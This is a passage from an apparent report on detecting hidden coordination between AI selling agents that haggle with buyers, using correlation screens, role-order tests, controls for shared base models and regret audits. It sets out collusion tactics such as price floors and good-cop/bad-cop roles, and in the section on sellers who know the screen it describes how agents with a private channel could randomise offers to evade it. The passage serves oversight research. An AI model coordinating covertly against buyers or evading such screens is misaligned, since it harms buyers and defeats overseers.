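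Haggling weakens this screen, because a van seller can lose a sale by exceeding the buyer's limit as well as by being undercut by a rival. If the buyer is comparing only A and B, B's final offer of 11,700 dollars looks isolated because it is 2,100 below A's. But the buyer will pay at most 12,000 dollars, so B could have asked for only 300 more. The overseer usually doesn't know that limit, and has to divide by an independent estimate of the van's value instead. The condition also relies on costs never falling below zero. Nothing similar limits what an item is worth to a buyer, so the overseer would need an extra assumption to apply the screen to agents that buy.

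The screen would miss a price floor, because a floor pushes final offers together instead of apart. The table lists which screens should catch each tactic. Its entries are inferences from how the screens work, as researchers do not appear to have tried any of them on agents that haggle with people.

| Screen | Common price floor | Harsh and mild roles |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of losing offers | May catch it, because offers at the floor ignore costs | May catch a harsh agent whose demands ignore the item's value |
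| Conditional independence | Catches a floor that moves, through positive correlation; may miss a fixed one | Catches agents that swap roles, through negative correlation; misses fixed roles |
| Exchangeability | Catches it if agents hold to the floor only against partners; misses it if every seller takes part | Catches an agent that is harsh only when its partner is there |
| Low variance | Catches it | Misses them |
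| Weak link between price and cost | Catches it | Mostly misses them |
| Missing close offers | Misses it | Marks them at times, but the buyer's limit may explain the gap |

### Who speaks first, and who follows whom

The usual screens do worst when agents keep fixed roles, such as one harsh and one mild. If agent A is always harsh and an overseer predicts its demands from its own past record, the prediction already includes the harshness, which therefore leaves no residual. The correlation between A's residuals and agent B's can then be zero even though the two work as a team. An overseer who suspects such roles needs tests of order, reaction and persistence.

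Brodt and Tuchinsky found that the good-cop/bad-cop tactic works only if the bad cop goes first, so the overseer can count how often A's opening demand comes before B's. Buyers often determine the order by writing to one seller first, so the count should include only buyers who wrote to both at about the same time. If the two agents are equally fast, A should reply first to about 50 of 100 such buyers, with a standard error of 5. Seventy would be four standard errors above that. But A may reply first because it runs on faster equipment, so the overseer should also check how quickly each agent answers buyers who are not talking to the other.

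To test whether B reacts to A, the overseer can take the buyers for whom A opened first and fit this equation to B's opening demands:

B's opening demand = a + (effect of public facts) + c × (A's residual) + error

The number c measures how B's demand changes with the unexplained part of A's. If c is −0.3 and A opens 600 dollars above its predicted price, B opens 180 dollars below its own. The overseer then estimates c again using buyers to whom B made the first offer. B cannot react to a demand A has not yet made, so c should be close to zero in these cases if B was reacting to A. If c is about the same whichever agent opened first, both agents are following something they knew beforehand, such as an assignment of roles or a public fact that the equation leaves out.

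B's reaction to A's price may be innocent if the buyer told B about it, so the log must include what each agent could see. If B's demands still follow A's when neither the buyer nor the marketplace told B about them, B learned of them by a route the log does not cover.

### Roles that persist

Kawai and Nakabayashi offer the closest model for testing whether roles persist. In Japanese procurement auctions, if every bid exceeds a secret limit, the purchaser announces the lowest bid and asks the same firms to bid again, typically half an hour later. Kawai and Nakabayashi selected 2,160 auctions in which the two lowest first-round bids differed by no more than 1 per cent of the limit. The runner-up bid lower than the leader in the second round in only 2.6 per cent of them. Firms with such close bids are practically interchangeable, so the runner-up should have done this about half the time,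 or slightly more often because only the runner-up could tell that the first-round bids were close.

A lasting difference in costs might explain this, so Kawai and Nakabayashi made the same comparison between the second- and third-lowest bidders. The firm that was behind overtook the other in 49 per cent of 5,218 auctions. Only the leader's position was fixed, as it would be if a ring had chosen the winner in advance. Firms that the authorities had prosecuted for bid rigging showed the same pattern. The final version of the study, published in 2022, links the suspicious firms to about 37 per cent of the projects in the data.

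In the van market, the nearest equivalent is a buyer who rejects every seller's first offer and asks them all for new ones. Suppose B and C are within 100 dollars of each other in the first round with 40 such buyers, and whichever agent was ahead stays ahead with 36 of them. If each case were a coin toss, the leader would stay ahead with 36 or more buyers about once in 11 million times.

With AI agents, though, nearly equal opening offers may not make the second round a matter of chance. Two firms with almost equal bids are probably alike in other ways, but two language models may reach the same opening price and then concede very differently. An agent that concedes quickly will usually beat one that holds firm, even if the two aren't coordinating. So if B is ahead in 36 of the 40 second rounds, its negotiating style may be the reason. If B and C take turns to lead after the first round and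 the early leader still nearly always wins, style is a much weaker explanation. *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2021) also uses near-ties, to tell contracts that firms share out among themselves from contracts that go to the firm with the lowest costs.

For roles that never change, a test based on exchangeability works better. The overseer compares how A behaves when B is selling to the same buyer with how it behaves when an unrelated seller, E, offers a similar van instead. Suppose A opens at 13,900 dollars on average with 60 buyers who are also talking to B, and at 12,500 with 60 similar buyers who are talking to E. If the standard deviation is 1,200 dollars in both groups, the standard error of the difference is 1,200 × √(2/60), or 219 dollars, and the actual difference of 1,400 dollars is 6.4 times as large. If A cannot see which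 other sellers a buyer has contacted, and buyers have not mentioned them, it is hard to explain how an independent agent could tell the two groups apart.

If A bargains equally harshly no matter who else is selling, the overseer cannot tell from the record of offers whether A is coordinating with other agents, and has to look at who owns A.

### Two sellers and 200 buyers

Suppose ten agents sell vans on a marketplace, and two of them, F and G, have each made an opening demand to the same 200 buyers. The overseer wants to know whether F's and G's demands are independent after accounting for public facts.

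The overseer first predicts every opening demand from the van's estimated value, its mileage, the date and any other information both sellers could see. If F asks one buyer for 13,100 dollars and the prediction was 12,600, F's residual is +500. If G asks the same buyer for 12,000 and the prediction was 12,300, G's residual is −300. Across all 200 buyers, the correlation r between the two sets of residuals is −0.35.

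Samples of independent offers also produce correlations that differ from zero by chance. Fisher's transform converts r into a number whose chance variation is approximately normal:

Z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)] = ½ ln(0.65 / 1.35) = −0.3654

With n buyers, the standard error of Z is 1/√(n − 3). Dividing by it gives the test statistic:

z = Z × √(n − 3) = −0.3654 × √197 = −0.3654 × 14.04 = −5.13

For a single pair chosen in advance, a z beyond 1.96 in either direction would be significant at the 5 per cent level. But ten agents form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. If all of them were independent, about two pairs would pass 1.96 by chance, and if the 45 tests did not affect one another, the chance of at least one false mark would be 90 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of pairs:

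0.05 / 45 = 0.0011

A normal variable falls more than 3.26 standard deviations from its mean with this probability, so the corrected threshold is about 3.3. F and G are well above it.

The correction can change which pairs fail a test. Bajari and Ye did not apply it to their 23 pairs. Applying it raises the threshold for the absolute value of z from 1.96 to about 3.07, and two of the four pairs that failed the independence test would then pass. Firms 2 and 4, with a z of −4.66, would still fail. Firms 2 and 5 would no longer fail the exchangeability test, since their p-value of 0.0041 is above the corrected limit of 0.0022.

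The value of z depends on the number of buyers as well as the size of the correlation. With 50 buyers instead of 200, a correlation of −0.35 gives a z of −2.5, which falls short of the corrected threshold. With 1,000 buyers, even a correlation of −0.11 would pass the threshold, although one agent's residuals would account for only about 1 per cent of the variation in the other's, compared with about 12 per cent at −0.35. An overseer should therefore report the size of the correlation alongside z.

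The formula also assumes that each buyer is an independent observation. If F and G reset their prices once a day and keep them for ten buyers, the 200 buyers amount to only about 20 independent observations, and z shrinks to −1.5. To avoid this error, an analyst can shuffle whole days of G's residuals against F's and count how often the shuffled records produce a correlation as strong as the real one. This method also helps when the agents' opening demands take only a few values, because the normal approximation may then be poor.

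### Why dependence is not yet coordination

Passing the threshold makes it very unlikely that F's and G's residuals are unrelated. It does not explain the relationship. A single missing fact could produce the whole correlation. Suppose half the buyers are businesses, and F, which specialises in fleet sales, opens 400 dollars above its average for them and 400 below it for private buyers. G does the opposite. If all other variation in each agent's demands has a standard deviation of 545 dollars, the correlation is

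−400² / (400² + 545²) = −0.35

The correlation can arise even if neither dealer knows that the other exists, and it disappears once the overseer adds the type of buyer to the prediction. Competition could also produce a correlation, if buyers tell G about F's high demands and G responds with low ones. A shared model or owner can also make offers depend on one another.

Zero correlation is not necessarily the right benchmark either. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* applies Fisher's transform and the Bonferroni correction to 77,684 automated bids made by 39 bidders over 24 days on Ethereum, a blockchain on which firms compete to assemble blocks of transactions. Even with pairs known to share an operator excluded, a screen with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent needed a correlation threshold between +0.50 and +0.81, 20 to 32 times what sampling error alone would require. More data did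 not lower the threshold, because the correlations among presumably honest bidders were real and not a product of small samples.

That market is very different from haggling over vans, and the thresholds are for positive correlation. For F and G, the overseer needs a threshold for negative correlation, based on pairs known to be independent in similar sales. If 5 per cent of those pairs have correlations below −0.40, then −0.35 is not unusual, whether it comes from 200 buyers or 20,000.

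Hespanhol and Aswani (2020), in *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments*, raise a related objection to tests that assume competitors always choose the best possible price. Real competitors make mistakes, so such tests mark too many of them as colluding. Their own test assumes that competitors usually come close to the best price and occasionally miss it by a lot, and the regulator checks whether the estimated misses fit that pattern. This assumption seems to fit language-model agents better, since some of them make costly mistakes when they bargain alone. Hespanhol and Aswani tried the test in simulations of two sellers that post prices.

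Dependence does not prove harm either. Suppose two sellers' demands are each spread evenly between 11,000 and 14,000 dollars. If the two always ask the same price, the lower demand averages 12,500 dollars. It averages 12,000 if the demands are independent and 11,750 if one is always as far above the middle as the other is below it. Taking turns being harsh therefore lowers the best offer buyers get, which helps them unless the harsh demand makes them accept a worse final price or the team raises all its demands. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* makes the equivalent calculation for rival buyers and finds that taking turns costs those buyers money. So the overseer should also check whether buyers who met both F and G paid more than similar buyers who met only one.

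### Sellers who know the screen

Harrington's *Detecting Cartels* separately considers how easily a cartel can beat a test, and there is now experimental evidence on this question. In *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023) showed randomly selected Japanese firms the evidence of their own illegal bid rigging. Afterwards, the firms' bids passed the test that had caught them, but the firms do not seem to have stopped colluding. A later version of the study attributes the change in bids to firms actively concealing evidence.

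AI agents could probably conceal coordination more easily than human cartels. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues argue that cartels would find it hard to evade a variance screen even if they knew about it, because they would have to coordinate more price changes. Agents with a private channel can coordinate a new price for every buyer with almost no effort. A team with a floor of 11,700 dollars could add a random amount of up to 1,000 dollars to each final offer, so that prices no longer bunched at the floor. But no final offer would fall below the floor, however little the van had cost its seller, so prices would still be only weakly linked to costs. An overseer can make evasion harder by running several screens for different patterns, keeping their thresholds private, and starting with records from before the sellers knew that anyone was checking.

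## Separating shared models and shared owners from coordination

F's and G's opening demands still had a correlation of −0.35 after the overseer accounted for the public facts. Before treating this as a sign of coordination, the overseer has to find out what else the two agents have in common. Their dealers may have bought the same software, given it similar instructions or subscribed to the same price guide, or one person may own both businesses.

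### Why copies of one model choose alike

Two agents that run on the same base model and read similar text make nearly the same calculation. Suppose the model overvalues tow bars by 300 dollars. Both agents will then ask for more whenever a van has one. If the overseer's prediction leaves out tow bars, both residuals will rise together, even if the two dealers have never heard of each other.

Anthropic has seen agents make near-identical choices in several experiments. In one, 30 agents running on the same model began work on a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them chose the name "mvp-game-loop" for their branch, a separate line of work on the code. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When another group had to build something impressive, more than half of the agents chose either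 a ray tracer (a graphics program) or a compiler that can compile itself, although they could have talked to one another and picked different projects. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different backgrounds and will not all run on its Claude models.

Those examples don't compare models with people. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and 301 people to answer 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. Some only had to give a valid answer, some had to match an unseen partner's answer, and some had to give a different answer from their partner's. The table shows how often two answers matched.

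| Task | Two copies of one model | Two different models | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58% | 36% | 14% |
| Match the partner | 72% | 52% | 31% |
| Differ from the partner | 27% | 8% | 4% |

A shared model can make agents look coordinated when they are not, but it can also make real coordination easier. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) cites work by Hayler and colleagues, who found that frontier agents coordinated well with copies of their own model and poorly with other models. An overseer therefore shouldn't rule out coordination between B and C just because they run on the same model.

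Copies are worse at choosing differently, which matters for the good-cop/bad-cop tactic. Suppose two copies have the same instructions and information, and each independently takes a harsh line with probability p. They choose the same role with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

This probability is never less than one half, and it is 0.58 if p is 0.7. So if two such agents take opposite roles with nearly every buyer they share, the shared model cannot be the reason. They must have different instructions, or some information must be passing between them. Similarly, two identical calculations with separate random variation produce residuals whose correlation is zero or positive, apart from sampling error, so a shared model alone does not explain F and G's −0.35.

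Naming a colour is very different from bargaining, and dealers' instructions may make agents on the same model behave quite differently. Ballestero and colleagues report that Imas and colleagues (2025) studied bargaining and found no evidence that AI-mediated interactions were more alike than human ones. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites the same work as showing that results still varied substantially depending on which person the agent bargained for.

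### How much shared models move bids together

The most direct measurement comes from auctions. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) created 60 agents by giving each of 20 models from 19 developers three different prompts. The agents bid for invented orders in a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. Each agent bid in 200 rounds at each of five randomness settings.

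Every order had six features, including its size, its urgency and the number of competing bidders. Xu and colleagues predicted each agent's bids from these features and correlated the residuals of every pair of agents. Because the result depends on what the auditor knows, they repeated the analysis with three imaginary auditors. The strictest one also allowed for squares and combinations of the features, and predicted each bid with a formula fitted to other rounds. At a low setting of randomness, the average correlations were:

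| What the auditor accounts for | Same model, different prompts (60 pairs) | Different models (1,710 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | +0.110 | +0.023 |
| All six features | +0.059 | +0.000 |
| All six, with squares and combinations | +0.053 | +0.0001 |

More than half of the apparent link between same-model agents disappeared once the auditor knew enough about the orders. The remaining link was positive on average (95 per cent interval 0.030 to 0.078), but it ranged from −0.05 to +0.17 across developers.

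The correlation was also small, at 0.053, which means one agent's residuals account for about 0.3 per cent of the variation in the other's. An overseer checking a single pair would need about 1,370 shared buyers for a correlation of that size to reach the usual 5 per cent significance level. With 200 buyers, the influence of a shared model would normally be too small to detect, and a strong correlation would need some other explanation.

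The result for different models is less certain because most of the 20 models were small or already old in 2026, such as Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Other research suggests that stronger models resemble one another more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. Agreement was higher for models from the same company, and higher still for pairs of accurate models.

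Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found something similar in trading. They had seven models each respond to 64 market scenarios, then removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and true value. What remained was more strongly correlated between more capable models, and having the same provider made no significant difference. But they did not remove the models' responses to price trends, volatility and analysts' views, which also varied between scenarios. Some of the correlation may therefore be a sensible shared reaction to public facts, which Xu and colleagues' stricter auditors removed. Ross and colleagues also averaged five answers per scenario, which cancels much of each model's random variation and makes the correlation stronger than it would be between single trades.

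*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher figure for forecasting, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Xu and colleagues explain the contrast with their own result by noting that forecasts have a true answer that all competent models approach, while bids do not. But part of the forecasting correlation comes from how error is measured. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so even forecasters who guessed independently around 50 per cent would have strongly correlated errors.

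On this evidence, learning that B and C use different models weakens the common-cause explanation but does not rule it out. The agents may also read the same misleading information. Ross and colleagues gave all the agents in a simulated market commentary claiming that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With neutral commentary, every trade by the three models tested moved the price towards its true value. With the misleading commentary, only 42 to 68 per cent of trades did, depending on the model. An error in a price guide could similarly mislead every van seller that subscribes to it.

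### Sampling temperature

The setting of randomness that Xu and colleagues varied is called temperature. A language model writes by giving each possible next piece of text a score and then drawing one at random, with higher scores more likely. Anthropic's *Glossary* explains that low temperatures keep a model to its most probable wording, while high ones produce more varied text. The software divides every score by the temperature T before converting it into a probability:

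probability of an option ∝ exp(score / T)

Suppose an agent can open at 12,500 dollars, which has a score of 2, or at 12,400 dollars, which has a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, it picks the higher figure 73 per cent of the time, and two copies that choose independently agree 61 per cent of the time. At 0.3, it picks the higher figure 97 per cent of the time, and the copies agree 93 per cent of the time. The copies agree less often at the higher temperature because it adds randomness that they do not share.

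Xu and colleagues' results fit this. With the strictest auditor, the correlation between same-model agents was:

| Temperature | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.070 | −0.025 to +0.154 |
| 0.3 | +0.053 | +0.030 to +0.078 |
| 0.6 | +0.009 | −0.025 to +0.031 |
| 1.0 | −0.008 | −0.032 to +0.014 |
| 1.4 | −0.004 | −0.024 to +0.015 |

The decline is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002 when the researchers shuffled the temperature labels within each developer's models). But the widely quoted +0.053 comes from the only temperature at which the interval excludes zero, and the correlation was no longer detectable by temperature 1.0.

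Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators could require a higher temperature, but this would change nothing for many current models. When Lee ran pricing agents from four companies in 2026, the default temperature was 1.0 for all four, and the GPT-5 models accepted no other value. According to Real Python, Anthropic's interface also rejects values other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

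Copies of a model can still behave alike at a temperature of 1.0. The models that Ballestero and colleagues tested ran at their default or recommended settings, and copies still gave the same answer 58 per cent of the time. Similar offers can be uncorrelated, because correlation measures whether two agents' offers rise and fall together, not whether they are the same. If two agents open at 12,500 dollars with every buyer, their opening offers are identical but have no variation to correlate. An overseer should therefore expect a shared model to show up first in similar typical offers, and only weakly in offers that move together.

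### Why one agent's prices are not enough

If an agent's bids move with a rival's but keep exactly the pattern they would have under competition, a test that uses only that agent's bids cannot detect the link. A test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate will flag the linked agent 5 per cent of the time, as often as it would flag an independent one. Similarly, if two coins always land the same way up, each still shows heads half the time, so someone who watches only one will never see anything unusual.

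Xu and colleagues prove this and confirm it in simulations. A test comparing pairs of bidders reliably detected strong links, while six statistics calculated from one bidder's record did little better than guessing. Xu and colleagues also argue that audits of calibrated regret, which measure how much an agent would have gained from better offers, can miss such links.

A link between two sellers' demands changes the best price a buyer can get, and the same happens when two agents bid to buy. If two dealers' agents bid for a van, each agent's bids might be spread evenly between 9,000 and 12,000 dollars. When the bids are independent, the higher one averages 11,000 dollars, two-thirds of the way up the range, because a low bid from one agent often comes with a high bid from the other. When the bids are always identical, the seller receives only 10,500 dollars on average, the midpoint of the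 range, although each agent's own bids look the same in both cases.

A loss of 500 dollars requires perfect agreement. If the unexplained parts of two bids follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 500 dollars, a correlation of 0.053 between them lowers the average best bid by about 8 dollars. The highest correlation Xu and colleagues found for any developer, 0.17, lowers it by about 25 dollars, and a correlation of 0.9 lowers it by 193 dollars. Shared models therefore seem to do little damage through this route alone, at least for models like those tested.

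The proof covers only tests of a single agent, and cartel investigators have long compared pairs of bidders, as Bajari and Ye did. A shared influence that lasts for many sales, such as a faulty price guide that changes once a month, can also leave a trace in one agent's record, because the agent's unexplained highs and lows will come in runs. In practice, a firm's own auditor who sees only the firm's agent cannot rule out that it moves with a rival's agent, while a marketplace operator who holds both records can at least compare them.

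### When ordinary pairs are already correlated

Comparing pairs works only if independent pairs look different from coordinated ones. This condition fails badly in Xu and colleagues' Ethereum data because many of the bidders, called builders, respond to the same events within seconds. Keeping the false-positive rate at 5 per cent in that data requires a correlation threshold between +0.50 and +0.81.

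A longer record does not lower this threshold, because it reduces only sampling error. Xu and colleagues checked this with 55 pairs of builders that had bid against each other at least 3,000 times, using first 100 auctions per pair and then 3,000. The correlation that chance alone would exceed 5 per cent of the time fell from 0.153 to 0.028, but the correlation that 5 per cent of the actual pairs exceeded barely changed, from 0.910 to 0.893.

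Those 55 pairs include builders that belong to one operator. Removing pairs with a known common operator from the full data gives the threshold of +0.81. To reach +0.50, Xu and colleagues also removed pairs that bid at almost the same moment, assuming that such pairs share equipment. If some of them are real competitors, +0.50 is too low. The researchers also tried subtracting five patterns common to all the bidders, which accounted for 86 per cent of the variation, but this raised the level expected by chance and left the observed level at 0.825.

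A high threshold can let real harm go undetected. Xu and colleagues estimate that five bidders whose residuals were correlated at +0.50 could take 4.6 per cent of the sellers' revenue without standing out from ordinary pairs.

Nobody has measured the equivalent threshold for agents that haggle. It may be much lower, because van sellers do not all react to the same event within the same second.

### Counting independent decision-makers

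Five pairs of bidding identities had the strongest correlations in the Ethereum data, up to +0.992, and almost never outbid each other for the lead. The explanation was lawful, since each pair belonged to a single operator, but a screen for conspiracy would have flagged these pairs first. Xu and colleagues conclude that regulators should stop trying to distinguish conspiracy from common operation by behaviour and instead count the independent decision-makers in a market.

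The researchers count competitors by grouping identities that share an operator. In one day's data with 48 builders, public labels linked 24 pairs to common operators. Marking every pair with a correlation above 0.80 found 23 of the 24 but also marked about 5 per cent of the other pairs. Grouping identities also changed the Herfindahl index, which measures market concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares, so it is 1 for a monopoly and 0.1 for ten equal firms. The researchers calculated it from how often each bidder held the leading bid. It was 0.0655 when they counted 40 identities separately and 0.2277 when they grouped them into 23 operators, an increase of 247.5 per cent. The first figure corresponds to about 15 equal competitors and the second to between four and five.

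If A, B and C each have a third of the sales, the index is 0.33 with three owners, 0.56 if one dealer owns A and B, and 1 if one dealer owns all three. A van buyer who knows the number of owners knows how many independent offers they are comparing, even if the overseer never proves what the agents did.

The method is far from ready to copy, however:

- The bidders were not language models. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of shared models in one setting and the correlations between ordinary bidders in another, and they acknowledge that only an argument connects the two.
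- The concentration figures come from one day and count leading bids, not completed sales.
- The labels covered only half of the builders, since a builder that never won a block could not have one. The 24 known pairs came from just six operators, so the detector's accuracy is uncertain.
- Grouping by behaviour alone was unreliable. At one threshold it split up an operator's five identities and merged two operators that the labels kept apart.

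Counting owners also misses a cartel, because three separately owned dealers who agree not to sell below 11,700 dollars would still count as three decision-makers. The count should instead depend on who controls the price. Two dealers shouldn't be counted as one just because they share a base model, since a shared model only weakly linked the bids in the auctions.

A marketplace operator has an advantage over outsiders studying Ethereum, because it knows which bank account receives the money and can require sellers to disclose their owners. It can also change what agents see, whereas Xu and colleagues could only observe, so their pessimism about telling conspiracy from other causes applies less here.

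### Tracing a correlation to its source

An overseer who can intervene as well as observe should first identify what the agents have in common, then compare the same agents under different conditions. Because this method compares each pair with itself, it also avoids much of the problem of honest pairs whose behavior is correlated.

1. **Establish ownership.** Check company registers, bank accounts and who holds title to the vans. If one person controls both agents, the correlation needs no further explanation, and the remaining question is whether the buyer knew.
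2. **Identify the vendor.** Find out who supplies and runs each agent, and whether the vendor uses one dealer's confidential figures in advice to another. Note any shared price guides or news feeds.
3. **Confirm the base model.** Ask for the exact version, the temperature if the dealer can set it, and the dates of any changes. Bargaining style is too weak a clue to the model. A watermark may become useful, since Anthropic's *Release notes* for late 2026 mention one in generated text, but the overseer would need a way to read it.
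4. **Compare the prompts.** Two dealers may both have left a vendor's template unchanged, which would explain similar offers. A prompt that assigns a role for certain buyers would be direct evidence of a plan.
5. **Run the agents in isolation.** Give copies of both agents the same vans and the same first messages from buyers, with no information about each other. Do this once with plain selling instructions and once with the dealers' own.
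6. **Compare the isolated runs with the live market.** Use opening demands, because later offers depend on how a buyer responded. Take one answer per buyer instead of an average of several, so that the runs contain as much randomness as the real offers.

Suppose F and G have different owners but the same base model, and their residuals had a correlation of −0.35 over 200 buyers in the live market. If the isolated runs give +0.05 with both sets of instructions, the gap is too large to be chance. Fisher's transform converts the correlations to −0.365 and +0.050, and the standard error of the difference is √(2/197), or 0.101, so they are about 4.1 standard errors apart. This calculation treats the live and isolated runs as independent samples, although they share the same buyers, so the overseer should confirm the result by resampling the buyers. The cause would then be something present only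 in the live market, such as messages between the agents, access to each other's offers, or buyers who tell one seller what the other said.

If the correlation is +0.05 with plain instructions but −0.34 with the dealers' own instructions, the dealers' instructions produce the pattern. The overseer can read them to find out why. There may be an innocent explanation, such as one dealer asking business buyers for higher prices while the other asks private buyers for higher prices. Or the instructions may tell the dealers' agents to take turns being harsh and mild with buyers.

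A marketplace can run a broader version of this test on all its sellers. It hides rivals' offers from every agent for a random half of buyers, then compares the average correlation between agents that share a model in each half. If the correlation is 0.06 in both, the likely cause is the shared model or a shared source of information. If it is 0.06 when offers are hidden and 0.40 when they are visible, the agents are reacting to one another. In Anthropic's pricing game, a run without the public board would have shown how much of the price matching came from agents watching one another and how much from similar agents making similar choices.

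To isolate the effect of a shared model, the overseer should compare same-model pairs of agents with different-model pairs that priced the same vans for the same buyers. Two agents' offers for one van will look more alike than offers for two different vans. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in research that had judged how alike language models are by comparing their answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Much of the similarity was what any answers to the same prompt have in common.

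Competing agents can also set clearly different prices when rivals' offers are visible than when they are hidden, if they lower their prices on seeing a lower offer. It is harder to explain by competition why an agent would raise its price and lose sales it could profitably have made.

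## Testing agents by regret and by changing their circumstances

An agent that keeps losing sales it could have made at a profit is either bargaining badly or benefiting its principal in some other way. An overseer can measure the loss. In 2024, Hartline and colleagues based an audit on this kind of measure for sellers whose pricing algorithms compete over many rounds. They treat a seller as non-colluding if it earns about as much as it could have against the prices its rivals actually charged.

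### Calibrated regret

Their measure is calibrated regret, which is how much an agent would have gained by consistently replacing each offer it made with a better one, judged in hindsight. Over T buyers it is

R = max over σ of (1/T) × Σₜ [(σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ)]

Here pₜ is the price the agent asked buyer t to pay, c is the agent's cost, and xₜ(p) is the chance that the buyer would have accepted price p if the rivals' offers had stayed the same. The rule σ replaces each price with another, such as 11,000 dollars wherever the agent asked for 14,000. The formula gives the largest average gain over the actual profit that any such rule would have produced.

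Suppose A asks every buyer for 14,000 dollars and 2 per cent accept. A's cost is 9,000 dollars, so it earns 5,000 on each sale and an average of 100 per buyer. At 11,000 dollars, it would have sold to 30 per cent of buyers and earned an average of 600 per buyer. If no other price would have done better, A's regret is 500 dollars per buyer. Either A bargains badly, or its dealer gains elsewhere, perhaps through B's sales.

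The 500 dollars is a loss only to a dealer who owns A alone. If the dealer also owns B, some of the buyers A drives away will buy B's van at 11,700 dollars, and each of those sales earns the dealer 700 dollars more than a sale by A at 11,000. An overseer should therefore also compare what B earns from buyers who have spoken to A with what it earns from similar buyers who haven't. If B earns 600 dollars more per buyer from the first group, that gain exceeds A's 500 dollar loss. A's harshness would then be profitable for the two agents together, though this alone wouldn't prove that they share a plan.

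Every agent that keeps to a common price floor has regret. In the weekly market without A, B and C both ask 11,700 dollars and each earns an average of 1,350 a week. If C's price stayed the same, B could ask 11,600, win every buyer and earn 2,600. B's regret is therefore at least 1,250 dollars a week, and so is C's. When the agents take harsh and mild roles instead, only the harsh agent has high regret. B, the mild agent, collects the profit but passes the audit because it is doing about as well as it can against A's price of 13,800 and C's of 11,900.

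The formula assesses each price separately because a seller may know something about its buyers. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at no more than 0.5. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same price as its partner. It earns about 0.178 per buyer, slightly more than it would with any single price. An audit that only compared the seller with its best fixed price would therefore find nothing wrong. But seller 1 would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and calibrated regret detects this. Assessing each price separately also matters for an agent that is harsh only with buyers who are also talking to its partner.

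Hartline and colleagues designed the audit for posted prices, so applying it to good-cop/bad-cop tactics is an inference. In haggling, an opening demand of $14,000 can be sensible if the agent then comes down to $11,500. So the overseer would have to compare whole bargaining strategies, such as "open at $14,000 and hold" and "open at $12,500 and concede", and estimate what each would have earned.

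An agent can also have high regret simply because it bargains badly. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) accept this in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, the sequel to the 2024 audit. They argue that good algorithms are easy to get and that a firm seeking profit has no reason to use a bad one. This argument is less convincing for language models that haggle. In TERMS-Bench, GPT-4o-mini broke off profitable negotiations even though it had no partner to help, and its user might not have known. An overseer should subtract from an agent's regret the amount that the same base model shows when it bargains alone with plain instructions.

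### What the agent must log, and for how long

The 2024 audit estimates how buyers would have responded to prices the agent didn't ask. For every buyer, the agent logs the price it asked, the probability with which it chose that price, and whether the buyer accepted. The audit weights each sale by one divided by that probability. Suppose A asks 11,000 dollars of a random 5 per cent of 1,000 buyers, and 15 of those 50 accept. Each sale counts as 20, so an estimated 300 of the 1,000 buyers, or 30 per cent, would have accepted that price.

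This works only for prices the agent sometimes tries. The 2024 version requires a minimum probability for every price in every round, which a seller can meet by occasionally choosing a price at random. With four possible prices and a minimum of 5 per cent, a fifth of buyers would get a random price.

The 2025 version drops this requirement and uses the worst case for untried prices. Because raising a price never increases sales, the audit counts an untried price as selling as often as the next lower price the agent did try. If A can ask 11,000, 12,000, 13,000 or 14,000 dollars but tries only the lowest and the highest, the audit counts 13,000 as selling to 30 per cent of buyers, the same as 11,000. That would have earned 1,200 dollars per buyer, so the regret of always asking 14,000 rises from 500 to 1,100. A seller can correct the figure by trying 13,000 now and then. Agents that nearly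 always open with the same offer, like GPT-5.4 in the Osaka experiment, would do badly under this rule.

The guarantee needs a lot of data. Let k be the number of possible prices, p̄ the highest price, π the smallest probability of any price the agent uses, and α the accepted chance of error. The audit passes a seller whose regret is at most r, and fails one whose regret is at least 2r, with probability 1 − α if

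T ≥ 2 ln(2k²/α) × (k p̄ / r)² × (1/π + 1)²

Detecting a regret of 500 dollars requires r to be 250. With four prices up to 14,000 dollars, a minimum probability of 5 per cent and an error rate of 5 per cent, T is about 286 million buyers. The formula covers the worst case, in which demand may change in any way from one buyer to the next, so fewer buyers are often enough. Hartline and colleagues still recommend the audit mainly for online markets with very frequent sales.

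A marketplace that can run experiments needs far less data. It could randomly assign 400 similar buyers to two copies of A, with 200 buyers offered a price of 14,000 dollars and 200 offered 11,000. If 2 per cent accept the higher price and 30 per cent accept the lower, the lower price earns 500 dollars more profit per buyer, with a standard error of about 82. This answers the narrower question of how two prices compare under stable conditions, which is the question that matters for A.

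### Unknown costs

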